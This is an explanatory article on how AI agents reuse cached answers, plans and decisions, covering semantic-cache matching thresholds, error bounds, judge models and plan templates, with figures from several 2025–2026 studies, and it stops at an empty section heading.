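# Cached decisions in AI agents: how reused judgments lock in errors and escape review

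## What a cached decision is and why agents reuse them

A cached decision is a judgment, plan or action that an AI agent has stored and may use again when a similar request arrives. An agent is a large language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools to do things like search a database, run code, send a message or move money. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) gives the usual definition of an agent as a language model plus memory, planning and tool use. Its example is a phone assistant asked for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow. The model writes a seven-step plan that includes working out the date, checking the weather, looking up flights and trains, and comparing prices. The agent then carries out the plan, mostly by calling other programs.

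Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one step or session to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a loop in which the agent reads from memory, acts on the new input and what it retrieved, and writes the outcome back at each step. Decisions are therefore stored and feed into later ones. Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

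A cache is a simpler and much older device, which programmers use to avoid doing the same work twice. Each entry has a key, which describes a request, and a value, which is the answer, plan or action stored for that request. When a new request comes in, the program compares it with the keys. If it treats one as a match (a hit), it uses the stored value. If it finds no match (a miss), it sends the request to the model and usually stores the model's answer as a new entry.

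A traditional cache requires an exact match. Caches for language models often match on meaning instead, because people rarely phrase a question the same way twice. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) post *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* (November 2025) gives the example of an IT help chatbot. One employee asks how to install the VPN app, another asks for a guide to setting up the company VPN, and both can get the same stored answer. Matching on meaning can also produce a wrong hit, where the program returns a stored decision that is incorrect for the new request.

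### Three ways to reuse a decision

For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refunds. Its rule is to refund goods that arrive damaged if the customer reports the damage within 30 days. On Monday, a customer writes that a kettle arrived five days ago with a cracked lid. The agent works out what it needs to check, looks up the order and the delivery date, judges that the facts meet the rule, and approves the refund. On Thursday, a different customer reports a cracked kettle.

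Under direct reuse, the program finds Monday's entry and returns "refund approved", or triggers the payment, with no new model call on the question. It checks only whether the two messages match. It doesn't work out what to check about the case, look at Thursday's delivery date or apply the rule, so if Thursday's kettle arrived six weeks ago, the shop pays anyway. Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, built a cache of this sort for an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment. A hit skips planning and tool use, while a miss runs the full pipeline. In their combined test, 36 of 80 queries were hits, and the median time saved per hit was 25.5 seconds.

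Adapted reuse keeps Monday's plan but not its verdict. The plan might be to look up the order, confirm that the delivery date falls within 30 days, ask for a photo, and refund the original card. A smaller model or an ordinary program fills in Thursday's order number and runs the steps, so the late kettle fails the date check. But the agent doesn't reconsider what to check, so if the shop excludes clearance items and Monday's plan had no step for that, Thursday's run won't either. Li and colleagues show why the plan is often the right thing to keep. A request for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai needs the same steps as one from Hefei to Beijing, but a different answer. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reuses plans in this way, extracting templates from earlier runs and adapting them to new tasks.

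Under guided reuse, the full model decides Thursday's case, but its prompt includes Monday's request and outcome. Formally, this skips no part of the decision, and the model can still check the date and refuse. But the prompt now contains an answer to a very similar question, and only experiments can show how much that answer influences the new one. The record can also be a rule drawn from many cases. Du gives the example of an agent that has processed hundreds of returns, condenses them into a rule about which damaged items qualify for express replacement, and loads that rule when the next request arrives. The agent then applies a policy that perhaps no one at the shop wrote.

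Real systems mix these approaches. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) describes a design with one threshold for returning a stored result directly and another for using it to guide a new generation. In *AgenticCache*, Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026) worked with simulated robots that act on a stored next step immediately, while a background model call confirms or corrects the choice some steps later. This kind of direct reuse with a late check is better suited to actions that are easy to reverse, such as a robot picking up an object, than to ones that are harder to reverse, such as a shop making a payment.

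### Prefix caching reuses computation, and the model still decides

Engineers also use "caching" for a technique with quite different risks, known as prefix caching, prompt caching or key-value caching. Before a language model produces its first word, it processes the whole prompt and computes arrays of numbers, called keys and values, for each piece of text. It then uses these arrays while generating. (These keys are unrelated to the cache key that describes a request.) If many prompts open with the same text, the provider can store the arrays for that text and load them the next time.

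In the refund case, the shop's ten-page returns policy might sit at the top of every prompt. With prefix caching, the provider processes those ten pages once. The model still reads Thursday's message and generates a new verdict, so Monday's verdict doesn't affect it. AWS makes the same distinction between prompt caching, which avoids recomputing the model's internal state, and request-response caching, which returns a stored answer. Only request-response caching can repeat an old mistake in a new case, but a figure for "savings from caching" can refer to either kind.

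### Why operators do it

The most obvious reason to reuse a decision is to save time and money. Li and colleagues found that producing the ticket plan with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, took about 25 seconds and cost 7 cents, before any step of the plan ran. They also estimate that about 30% of the requests such assistants receive are identical or similar. An operator with millions of users therefore pays repeatedly for nearly the same text, which explains the interest in plan caching and the large savings its developers report.

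Amazon's advice to its own customers suggests that reusing decisions has become ordinary practice. AWS's *AGENTCOST02-BP03 Use intelligent caching to reduce redundant model invocations*, a page of design guidance for people who build agents, recommends both direct and adapted reuse. For direct reuse, an agent stores answers and returns them for requests above a similarity threshold, with 0.95 as an example. For adapted reuse, it stores plans for recurring work such as onboarding checklists, support triage and routine reports, then fills in the current details "rather than regenerating new plans each time". AWS rates the risk of going without such caching as high. The page doesn't show how many operators follow the advice, and AWS sells the services involved, but this is mainstream engineering guidance from one of the largest cloud providers.

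In the test described in the November 2025 post, AWS streamed 63,796 chatbot queries, many of them paraphrases of each other, through a cache that started empty. The day's bill fell from $49.50 to $6.80 and the average wait from 4.35 seconds to 0.51. At that setting, about 91% of the hits answered the user's question correctly. The other 9% of the 57,577 hits comes to roughly 5,000 wrong answers in a day. The savings may justify that error rate for general chat, but it would be much harder to justify if the errors were wrong refunds or account closures.

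AWS also lists consistency as a benefit, and for decisions about people this is probably the best argument for caching. Two customers with the same cracked kettle should get the same answer, but agents are bad at this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of them a customer-service simulation with refunds and cancellations. Even with randomness in word choice turned off where possible, agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Some models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The researchers note that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust.

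Their measure of outcome consistency also shows a limit of the argument. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in all five or fails all five scores 1. Caching produces this same kind of consistency, because later decisions agree with the first whether or not it was right.

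### One decision, a thousand requests

Suppose an agent gets 2% of refund decisions wrong, and 1,000 customers send requests so alike that the same verdict is right for all of them. If the agent decides every case afresh and its errors are independent, it makes 20 errors on average. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so the total nearly always lands between 10 and 30. If the agent instead decides once, stores the verdict and reuses it for the other 999 requests, there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance that all 1,000 decisions are wrong. The mean is still 20, but the standard deviation is about 140.

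The difference between cached and fresh decisions disappears when errors are averaged over many kinds of request. A shop with 500 stored verdicts, each covering its own group of customers, would expect about ten wrong entries and an overall error rate near 2%, which looks normal. But every customer covered by those ten entries gets the wrong answer, and gets it again if they ask a second time. Caching also makes checking more efficient, because one careful check of a stored verdict covers a thousand customers, while one check of a fresh decision covers a single customer.

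Assuming that errors are independent makes fresh decisions look better than they are, however, because a model that misreads a rule once will often misread it again. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications. They prepared two sets of documents for each question and answer, so that the model met the same problem twice with different details. When GPT-5.5 got the first version wrong, it got the second wrong 67.2% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it got the first right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 76.0% and 7.1%. Toles and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs in the model and few from chance.

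In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in correctness that depends on the question rather than the run. This can also be read as the correlation between two runs on the same question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

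In the refund example, if p is the error rate and the errors on any two of n requests have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). For GPT-5.5 on the mortgage questions, ρ is roughly the gap between the two error rates, 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57.

| How the 1,000 decisions come about | Correlation of errors | Mean errors | Standard deviation |
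|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, independent | 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| Fresh, lowest GAIA value in Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.30 | 20 | 77 |
| Fresh, GPT-5.5 in Toles and colleagues | 0.57 | 20 | 106 |
| Fresh, highest GAIA value in Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.77 | 20 | 123 |
| One cached decision | 1 | 20 | 140 |

The middle rows are only a rough guide because both studies used harder tasks, with error rates far above 2%. In those rows, fresh decisions on near-identical requests are still much closer to the cached case than to a thousand independent draws.

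For the same reason, repeating a decision several times and storing the most common verdict may not make an entry safe. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports that a majority vote among candidate workflows can choose a wrong one even when a correct one is available. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the vote failed under both of two methods for generating candidates in 15 tasks, and in 14 of them both methods led to the same wrong workflow. With GPT-4o-mini, this happened in only 5 of 22 such tasks. Voting removes errors that differ between attempts, and how much they differ depends on the model and the method.

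Caching, then, contributes more to an error's persistence than to its repetition. An agent that decides afresh at least has the new customer's facts, and its decision changes as soon as the shop rewrites the rule in the prompt or moves to a better model. A directly reused decision stays the same until something removes it.

### The life of an entry

Agents often store an answer in the cache without checking it. In sample code published by AWS, when a request has no match in the cache, the program calls the model, stores the answer on the next line and returns it to the user. Everyone whose request matches later gets that first answer.

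The program next matches each new request against stored ones, which determines who receives a reused decision. The more requests it treats as alike, the more the operator saves and the more people a mistake can affect. AWS advises operators to share caches across agents, because five agents with separate caches have to fill five of them and never benefit from each other's hits. But if one agent stores a bad decision in a shared cache, all five can reuse it.

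The agent keeps reusing the entry until it is removed. The entry may expire at a fixed time, or the operator may delete it when the data behind it changes. To do that, the operator has to know what the entry was based on. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) proposes a database of agents' past runs that would store, with every cached judgment, the state of the run, the question and the model configuration behind it, so that the system can find and refresh the judgments that a change affects. An entry that holds only a question and an answer, like those in the AWS sample, gives an operator little to search by when the returns policy changes from 30 days to 14.

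The last step is review, in which someone makes the agent's reused decisions again from scratch and compares the results. Ordinary monitoring is a poor substitute. For example, the alarms in AWS's cost guidance go off when the hit rate falls below its target, but that rate includes wrong hits as well as right ones.

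## How a new request is judged to match an old one

Semantic caching matches a new request to an old one by meaning. GPTCache, an open-source program from 2023, set the pattern that most later designs copy or modify. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes that pattern step by step.

The program passes the new request to an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program then looks for the stored key whose vector is closest to the new one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors together number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles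 score 0. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Finally, the program compares the score with the similarity threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the program returns the stored answer, which counts as a hit. Otherwise, it sends the request to the language model. The model plays no part in a hit, so the method works only if a high score means that the old answer fits the new request.

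### Similar requests can need opposite answers

Similar requests often need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of one customer who asks how to pause a subscription and another who asks how to cancel it. The questions look almost identical to an embedding model, but they need different answers. In the refund case, the shop's 30-day rule means that "my kettle came five days ago with a cracked lid" should be approved and "my kettle came five weeks ago with a cracked lid" should be refused, though the two requests differ by only one word.

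A cache can also miss a valid match. "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?" need the same answer, but Singh and colleagues note that such a pair can fall below a cautious similarity threshold. Good and bad matches have overlapping similarity scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

Matching is harder for agents that look things up, because the deciding fact may not be in the cache key. Two customers can send identically worded requests about kettles delivered months apart, and even an exact-match cache would treat the requests as the same.

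Requests within conversations are also hard to match, because a reply like "yes, the second one" can't be understood without the earlier turns. Xin and Abouelseoud cite a study of multi-turn conversations in which embedding distance separated acceptable from unacceptable reuse with an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.74. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good match above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

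To see what a threshold does in practice, Xin and Abouelseoud replayed about 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches from two public benchmarks. The cache started empty and filled as the requests arrived. Each benchmark sorts its requests into classes whose members should share an answer, and a hit counted as right if the old and new requests were in the same class. The last column below is their error rate divided by their hit rate.

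| Requests | Threshold | Hits | Wrong answers, share of all requests | Wrong answers, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

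For the chatbot prompts, going from 0.97 to 0.99 halves both the wrong answers and the hits, so the share of hits that are wrong stays at about 7%.

However, many of the reused answers counted as errors were acceptable. The benchmark labels record whether two questions belong to the same class, not whether the stored answer would serve the new question. Xin and Abouelseoud had one annotator re-judge samples without seeing the labels, and they estimate from this that 81–88% of the hits labeled wrong at similarities of 0.97 and above were fine to reuse. One such pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and the same words in a different order. Correcting for this lowers the chatbot error rate at 0.97 from 5.2% to about 0.95%.

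Between 0.80 and 0.97 the labels were better, though still poor for searches. For the chatbot, the annotator accepted 12% of the hits labeled wrong and rejected 4% of those labeled right. For searches, the shares were 40% and 12%. Applying all these shares to the loosest threshold would lower the chatbot error rate from 11.4% to roughly 7% and the search error rate from 34.3% to roughly 22%. These corrected figures are very approximate, because each share for this middle range rests on only 25 examples, but they still mean that a loose threshold gives many people wrong answers.

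The full chatbot benchmark has 63,796 prompts, the same number as the AWS test described earlier, so AWS very probably used the same data. If AWS also used the same labels to grade hits, its figure of 9% wrong is likely too high as well.

### A lower bound on wrong hits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, prove a limit that applies to any matching rule, however clever:

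P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − P(entry is right for the request) / P(hit)

An entry can't have more correct hits than there are requests it suits. Dividing the number of those requests by the number of hits gives the largest share of hits that could be correct, so at least the remaining share must be wrong.

Suppose a cache entry suits 300 out of 1,000 requests, but the cache returns it for 400. At least 100 of those hits, or a quarter, are wrong. If the 400 include only 200 of the suitable requests, half the hits are wrong.

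The bound constrains errors only when an operator pushes the hit rate above the share of requests that really do repeat. With a hit rate of 20% in the same example, the right-hand side is negative, so a perfect matching rule could make no errors.

The same argument applies to a whole cache, if "right" means that some stored answer fits the request. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) analyzed 120,000 searches from the web-search benchmark and found that 30% had no counterpart with the same meaning anywhere in the stream, so no cache could answer more than 70% of them correctly. At a threshold of 0.80, Xin and Abouelseoud's cache answered 85.6% of searches. If the 30% figure holds for their slightly larger stream, at least 18% of those answers (1 − 70/85.6) had to be wrong however good the matching was, and by the benchmark's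 labels 40% were wrong.

This is a problem for operators who manage a cache by its hit rate, as AWS encourages with its suggested alarms. The obvious way to silence a low-hit-rate alarm is to lower the similarity threshold, but past a certain point every additional hit is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trace false matches to the key's tolerance for changes in wording. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one character of the input changes, so near-identical inputs don't match. A semantic cache needs a key that barely changes when the wording changes slightly, because otherwise it would miss every paraphrase. This also makes it match requests that are worded almost the same but need completely different responses, including requests that an attacker writes to match someone else's.

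### A threshold for each entry, under an error limit

One response is to stop using a single threshold, because some entries can be matched more loosely than others. People phrase a question about opening hours in many ways, and the same answer works for all of them. But a question about pausing a subscription can closely resemble questions that need different answers. vCache, a 2025 design, has the operator set a limit on the error rate and then learns a separate rule for each stored entry.

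When the program calls the model instead of reusing the closest matching entry, it can compare the fresh answer with the stored one. It then labels the entry with whether the stored answer would have been right at that similarity, for example 0.93. Once an entry has four labels, the program fits an S-shaped curve that estimates the chance of a right answer at each similarity. Four points make for a very uncertain curve, so the program uses a deliberately low estimate of that chance.

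The program then draws a random number to decide whether to reuse the answer. In Cui and colleagues' statement of the rule, it serves the stored answer with probability δ / (1 − α), up to a maximum of 1, where δ is the error limit and α is a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the answer is right. With a 1% limit and a 5% risk of a wrong answer, it serves the stored answer one time in five and otherwise calls the model. The chance of serving a wrong stored answer is then 0.2 × 5% = 1%, which is the operator's limit.

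The drawback is a very low hit rate. With a 1% limit, Xin and Abouelseoud's copy of vCache answered only 1.2% of chatbot prompts and 0.8% of web searches from the cache. Even with a 7% limit, neither figure reached 4%. Cui and colleagues, who also rebuilt vCache from its official code, got 16.4% and 3.5% at the 1% limit. The results for chatbot prompts differ so much that neither should be taken as vCache's general hit rate. Small implementation choices probably matter a lot, such as when the program stores a paraphrase as a new entry, because each new entry starts without labels.

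Both teams found that vCache is held back by entries with too few labels. In Cui and colleagues' tests, 33–64% of its decisions involved an entry with fewer than four labels, which vCache never reuses. It made 12–55% as many errors as the operator had allowed. Cui and colleagues call the difference an unspent error budget and built a system named Surplus to use it.

Surplus pools labels across groups of paraphrases, so it can judge a new entry using labels from similar ones. It sorts requests into bands by estimated risk and reuses answers in the safest bands first. It opens riskier bands only while the estimated error rate across the whole stream of requests stays under the limit. To keep that estimate accurate, it audits a random share of the requests it would otherwise answer from the cache by sending them to the model. If it audits 5% of them, each wrong stored answer it catches implies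 about 19 others that it served unchecked. When the estimated error rate exceeds the limit, Surplus closes bands again.

With a 1% limit, Surplus answered 25.5% of chatbot prompts and 6.9% of web searches from the cache, compared with 16.4% and 3.5% for vCache. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of data and limit that the researchers tried, while vCache did so in 14.

This is a clear improvement for ordinary search traffic. In decisions about people, though, using the rest of the error budget means giving more people wrong answers, so a shop might prefer to leave it unused. vCache is designed to bound the chance of error on every request, while Surplus bounds the share of errors over a whole stream. Under a 1% limit on the whole stream, a cached entry that serves 1% of customers could be wrong every time, as long as the other entries are right.

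### A second model as judge

A model can also check whether the old answer fits the new request. Krites, which Singh and colleagues built at Apple, does this in the background after the user has received a reply.

Krites is designed for a cache with two tiers. One holds answers that people or larger models have prepared and reviewed offline, and the other holds whatever the system generated recently. When a new request falls just short of the threshold for a reviewed answer, the user gets a recent stored answer or a fresh one, as usual. Meanwhile, a judge model reads the new request, the old request and the reviewed answer, without delaying the reply to the user. If the judge approves, Krites copies the reviewed answer into the second tier under the new request's key, and later users with the same question get it.

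Krites mainly fixes missed matches, since it leaves the existing thresholds unchanged and doesn't check the hits they already produce. In a simulation on the same two benchmarks, it raised the share of requests that got a reviewed answer from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for searches. The overall hit rate stayed the same.

But the simulation did not use a judge model. It approved a match whenever the benchmark put the two requests in the same class, so its decisions were always correct by the benchmark's standard. As a check, Singh and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to judge 100 borderline pairs, and it agreed with human reviewers on 99. That is encouraging, though with only 100 pairs the true rate of disagreement could still be around 5%.

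They also argue that false approvals raise the error rate by no more than ε × p, where ε is the rate of false approvals among judged pairs and p is the share of traffic that goes to promoted answers. But ε should be measured among promoted answers, because those are the ones users see. Suppose the judge examines 1,000 pairs, of which 100 really match, and it approves those 100 plus 10 others. False approvals are then 1% of the judged pairs but 9% of the promoted answers. Even with ε at 9%, the bound holds only if the bad promotions receive no more than a proportional share of the traffic to promoted answers.

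The judge approves the reviewed answer for one wording, but the cache then serves it for any request close enough to that wording. Each promotion extends the answer to similar requests that no judge has seen.

The alternative is to run the judge before the user gets the answer. Singh and colleagues rejected this because it adds a model call to many requests, which reduces the time that caching saves. Xin and Abouelseoud tested it with a cache that serves matches above 0.97 directly and treats matches below a lower cutoff (0.80 at its loosest) as misses. For matches in between, a judge scores how well the stored answer suits the new request, and the cache serves the answer only if the score is high enough.

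They compared each version with a plain threshold at the same error rate. With a perfect judge, the hit rate rose by up to 20.6 percentage points for chatbot prompts and 27.9 for searches. They then replaced the perfect judge with a small off-the-shelf model trained to rank search results, setting its cutoff on the first half of the borderline requests and testing it on the second half. For chatbot prompts, the gain shrank to 0.9–3.1 points. For searches, the model made results worse at five of the six settings and no better at the sixth. Its AUC on the borderline searches was only about 0.6, and plain similarity ranked them better.

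Most of the benefit in the perfect-judge simulations depends on a judge that operators don't automatically have. Larger off-the-shelf models of the same general kind did about as badly as the untrained small judge. Training the small judge on labeled borderline cases from the same source helped. It then beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets, with best gains of 6.9 points for chatbot prompts, 2.3 for searches and 0.9 for Quora questions. The researchers didn't test a full-size language model as the judge, but the Claude result suggests that one could do much better. Xin sells a verification service based on these methods, although the untrained judge's results don't favor it.

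Delay is a minor objection to using a judge, at least a small one. Each check took about 33 milliseconds, and because only some requests needed one, the average delay was 9 to 19 milliseconds. By comparison, users in the AWS test waited more than four seconds on average without a cache.

Two fixes that need fewer resources failed. The first let requests match only if they shared a main verb. This rule separates "pause" from "cancel" but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio", and the judge did no better on the pairs that remained. The second, a form of adapted reuse, had a language model rewrite rejected answers to fit the new request. A model then graded 22–61% of the rewrites as wrong, depending on the dataset. The grading was probably too harsh, because it compared each rewrite with an independently written answer.

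The benchmarks are also all biased in favor of caching because they are full of paraphrases, and GPT-4o-mini wrote many of those in the chatbot set. According to the labels, about 77% of borderline matches in the chatbot set and 48% in the search set were correct. Xin and Abouelseoud then looked at real messages that customers sent to Amazon and Comcast on Twitter, where between 1% and about 5% of borderline matches were correct. They counted a match as correct only when the company had sent both customers nearly the same reply, which must miss some correct matches. Even so, customer support messages are much closer to what the refund agent handles than paraphrases are, and they seem to offer far fewer safe matches.

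### Checking the conditions behind the answer

None of these methods can distinguish between the two customers who send the same words about kettles delivered months apart. To do that, the cache has to store what the first decision depended on. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeCache, which uses similarity only to find a candidate and then checks whether the conditions behind the stored answer still hold.

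To decide whether to reuse a stored answer, SafeCache lists the conditions that must hold, such as who the request concerns, what they have permission to do, what evidence supports the answer and what a tool returned. It then lists facts from the new request and its context. For each condition, it finds the fact that best supports it and scores the match between 0 and 1. The mismatch is the average amount by which these scores fall short of 1.

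The average mismatch can be low even when a new request barely meets a crucial condition. If Monday's refund rested on four conditions, and Thursday's request fully supports three but scores 0.2 on the delivery date, the average mismatch is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. SafeCache therefore also checks for contradictions with a separate set of rules, and a single contradiction blocks direct reuse whatever the average. It then chooses between returning the stored answer, having a verifier model check it, and generating a new one. Verifier calls are limited, so SafeCache uses them for borderline cases.

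Pan and colleagues tested this on 3,225 pairs of requests in which something relevant might have changed, such as the state of a booking, the result of a tool call, the date or the user's permissions. At a middle setting, SafeCache safely reused an answer for 40.2% of requests, and 0.37% of its hits were unsafe. A plain threshold of 0.90 safely reused an answer for 39.7%, but 10.4% of its hits were unsafe. At its safest setting, vCache safely reused an answer for 38.5%, and 0.8% of its hits were unsafe. That is about ten unsafe answers in this test, compared with about five for SafeCache, so SafeCache's advantage over vCache is small in absolute terms.

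Removing the contradiction rules lowered safe reuse to 31.9% and raised the unsafe share to 0.94%. At the most cautious setting, generating a new answer for every borderline case instead of using the verifier eliminated unsafe hits but lowered safe reuse by 13 percentage points.

For agents that make decisions, this is the most promising of the four designs because it checks whether the facts behind the old decision have changed. But it can only check the conditions its rules extract, and the test consisted largely of the kinds of change those rules look for. It also needs the new facts. If the agent hasn't looked up Thursday's delivery date, there is nothing to compare with Monday's, and looking it up means running part of the agent again. That seems worthwhile for a refund, although it gives up some of the speed that made direct reuse attractive.

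### What an error guarantee assumes

An operator may want a guaranteed limit on errors, such as no more than 1% of requests getting a wrong stored answer. Several methods offer one, but they all learn from past requests, so the guarantee depends on how closely future requests resemble past ones.

The simplest method finds the loosest threshold that keeps errors under the limit on early traffic, then leaves it fixed. The mathematics works if the requests are exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival was equally likely, so the early ones are a fair sample of the rest. Cui and colleagues sorted a stream of requests by topic, replayed it, and set the threshold on the first 10%. The threshold was safe on the first topics but far too loose for the later ones. With a limit of 1%, the error rate ended between 11.4% and 12.5%.

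Sorting requests by topic is artificial, but a faulty batch of kettles, a new product line or the week after Christmas can also bring a shop requests unlike those in its calibration sample. In the Comcast messages, the share of borderline matches that were safe to reuse rose from 1.0% in the earlier period to 5.2% in the later one. Training a judge on the earlier messages lowered its AUC on the later ones from 0.86 to 0.68. The Amazon messages had no such shift, and training helped there.

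vCache's promise also assumes that requests are independent draws from one fixed source, and that an S-shaped curve describes the risk. It keeps learning as it goes, which helps. On the sorted stream with a 1% limit it stayed within bounds, and its worst result in any test was 1.43 times the limit. Surplus relies less on the assumption, because its random audits give an unbiased count of the errors served so far in whatever order requests arrive. An audit can still only reveal errors that have begun, so a sudden change will mislead some customers before the cache tightens.

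A guarantee can fail even when nothing changes, if one of its inputs is an estimate. *Many Steps into One*, by Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), considers a rule that lets a stored answer replace the model only if the answer is reliable enough compared with the model's own accuracy, which has to be estimated from a sample of runs. In one example, when a stored answer is no better than the model, the rule should accept it at most 5% of the time. The rule accepts it 34% of the time when the model's accuracy is estimated from 20 runs, and still 8% of the time with 1,000 runs.

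The most serious assumption is that wrong answers can be identified. A live cache has no set of correct answers to check against, so it relies on a feedback signal, usually a comparison between the stored answer and the model's fresh answer. Cui and colleagues say that a budget is only as strict as that signal. When they replaced one judge model with a stricter one, Surplus and vCache served only 44–62% of the hits they had served before, on the same requests and under the same limits.

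If a cached answer counts as correct when it matches the model's own fresh answer, the guarantee covers only disagreement with the model, which may itself be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-8B on questions that require several facts in sequence. It correctly answered 63% of two-step questions, 31% of three-step questions and 19% of four-step questions. A cache that reproduced its four-step answers perfectly would record no errors, even though 81% of those answers would be wrong.

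## Replaying stored plans and actions without a fresh judgment

When a cache matches a new request to an old one and the stored entry is a plain answer, the program returns it. A stored procedure has to work for requests other than the one that produced it, so most systems record the finished run, remove the details specific to that request, and store the rest as a template. When a matching task arrives, they fill in its details and carry out the steps. Later runs then depend on judgments that the full model made only once, during the first run.

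### From one finished run to a template

Agentic Plan Caching, Zhang and colleagues' system, goes through all of these steps. It serves agents in which a planner model chooses what to find out next and an actor model, with access to the documents, finds it. The two models take turns for up to ten rounds, until the planner has an answer. In the main tests, the planner was GPT-4o and the actor was Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and cheaper model.

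One test question is to calculate Costco's working capital ratio for the 2019 financial year, defined there as total current assets divided by total current liabilities. GPT-4o identifies the two figures it needs and requests them from the actor, which finds $23,485 million and $23,237 million in the balance sheet. GPT-4o then divides the first by the second to get 1.01.

The system then cleans up the log of the run. An ordinary program removes the planner's long reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini removes company names, years and numbers. The result is a short template: get total current assets and total current liabilities, then divide the first by the second. The system stores the template under the keyword "working capital ratio".

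That keyword is the cache key. For each new request, GPT-4o-mini names the overall goal without the details, and the system looks for an identical stored keyword. GPT-4o plans only when there is no match. When a later question is about Best Buy's ratio in 2021, the keywords match, so Llama-3.1-8B also takes over the planner's job. It rewrites the template's first step for Best Buy, the actor returns $12,540 million and $10,521 million, and Llama divides them to get 1.19.

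Zhang and colleagues match requests by keyword because comparing whole requests gives too much weight to names and dates, which don't affect the plan. They require an exact match to avoid wrong hits. When they accepted any keyword with a similarity above 60%, hits on a financial benchmark rose from 46% to 64% of questions, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77%. On balance, nearly half of the extra hits replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

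### What the templates save and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on six sets of questions. FinanceBench covers company accounts, TabMWP has math problems based on tables, QASPER has questions about research papers, and AIME is a math competition for school students. GAIA, mentioned earlier, is a benchmark for general assistants.

| Benchmark | Cost without cache | Cost with cache | Accuracy without cache | Accuracy with cache |
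|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | $4.03 | $1.86 | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| TabMWP | $3.35 | $2.03 | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| QASPER | $2.14 | $0.78 | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| AIME 2024 | $1.14 | $0.85 | 64.52% | 61.29% |
| AIME 2025 | $1.34 | $0.81 | 61.29% | 58.06% |
| GAIA | $69.02 | $16.27 | 37.58% | 36.97% |

On average, the cache cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the uncached accuracy. The largest saving was on GAIA, where the agent answered one fewer question correctly out of 165 with the cache. GAIA's tasks are so varied that few matched a stored keyword at the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the saving to later points in each run, when the agent revised its plan and could reuse an earlier structure.

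The templates supply much of the planning that the large model would otherwise do. When Llama-3.1-8B planned every FinanceBench question without them, 54% of the answers were correct. When GPT-4o-mini was the small planner on GAIA, also without templates, 19% were correct.

However, an average over all requests can understate the accuracy lost on those that use a template. On FinanceBench, about 46% of questions used one, and overall accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Questions without a matching template still go to GPT-4o, so the templates should account for nearly all of the loss, or about 12 points on the questions that used one (5.5 / 0.46). Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy was about the same with and without a matching template. Both can be true if the recurring questions are easier ones that GPT-4o would have answered correctly more than 95% of the time.

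All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A better small planner would probably lose less accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen-2.5-7B as the small planner, FinanceBench accuracy rose from 85.5% to 90%, a point below the uncached agent. But caching can reduce accuracy more when the large planner is better. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet planning when the cache had no match and Llama adapting the cached templates, accuracy was 88%, compared with 94.5% when Claude planned everything.

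### Storing a run without knowing that it was right

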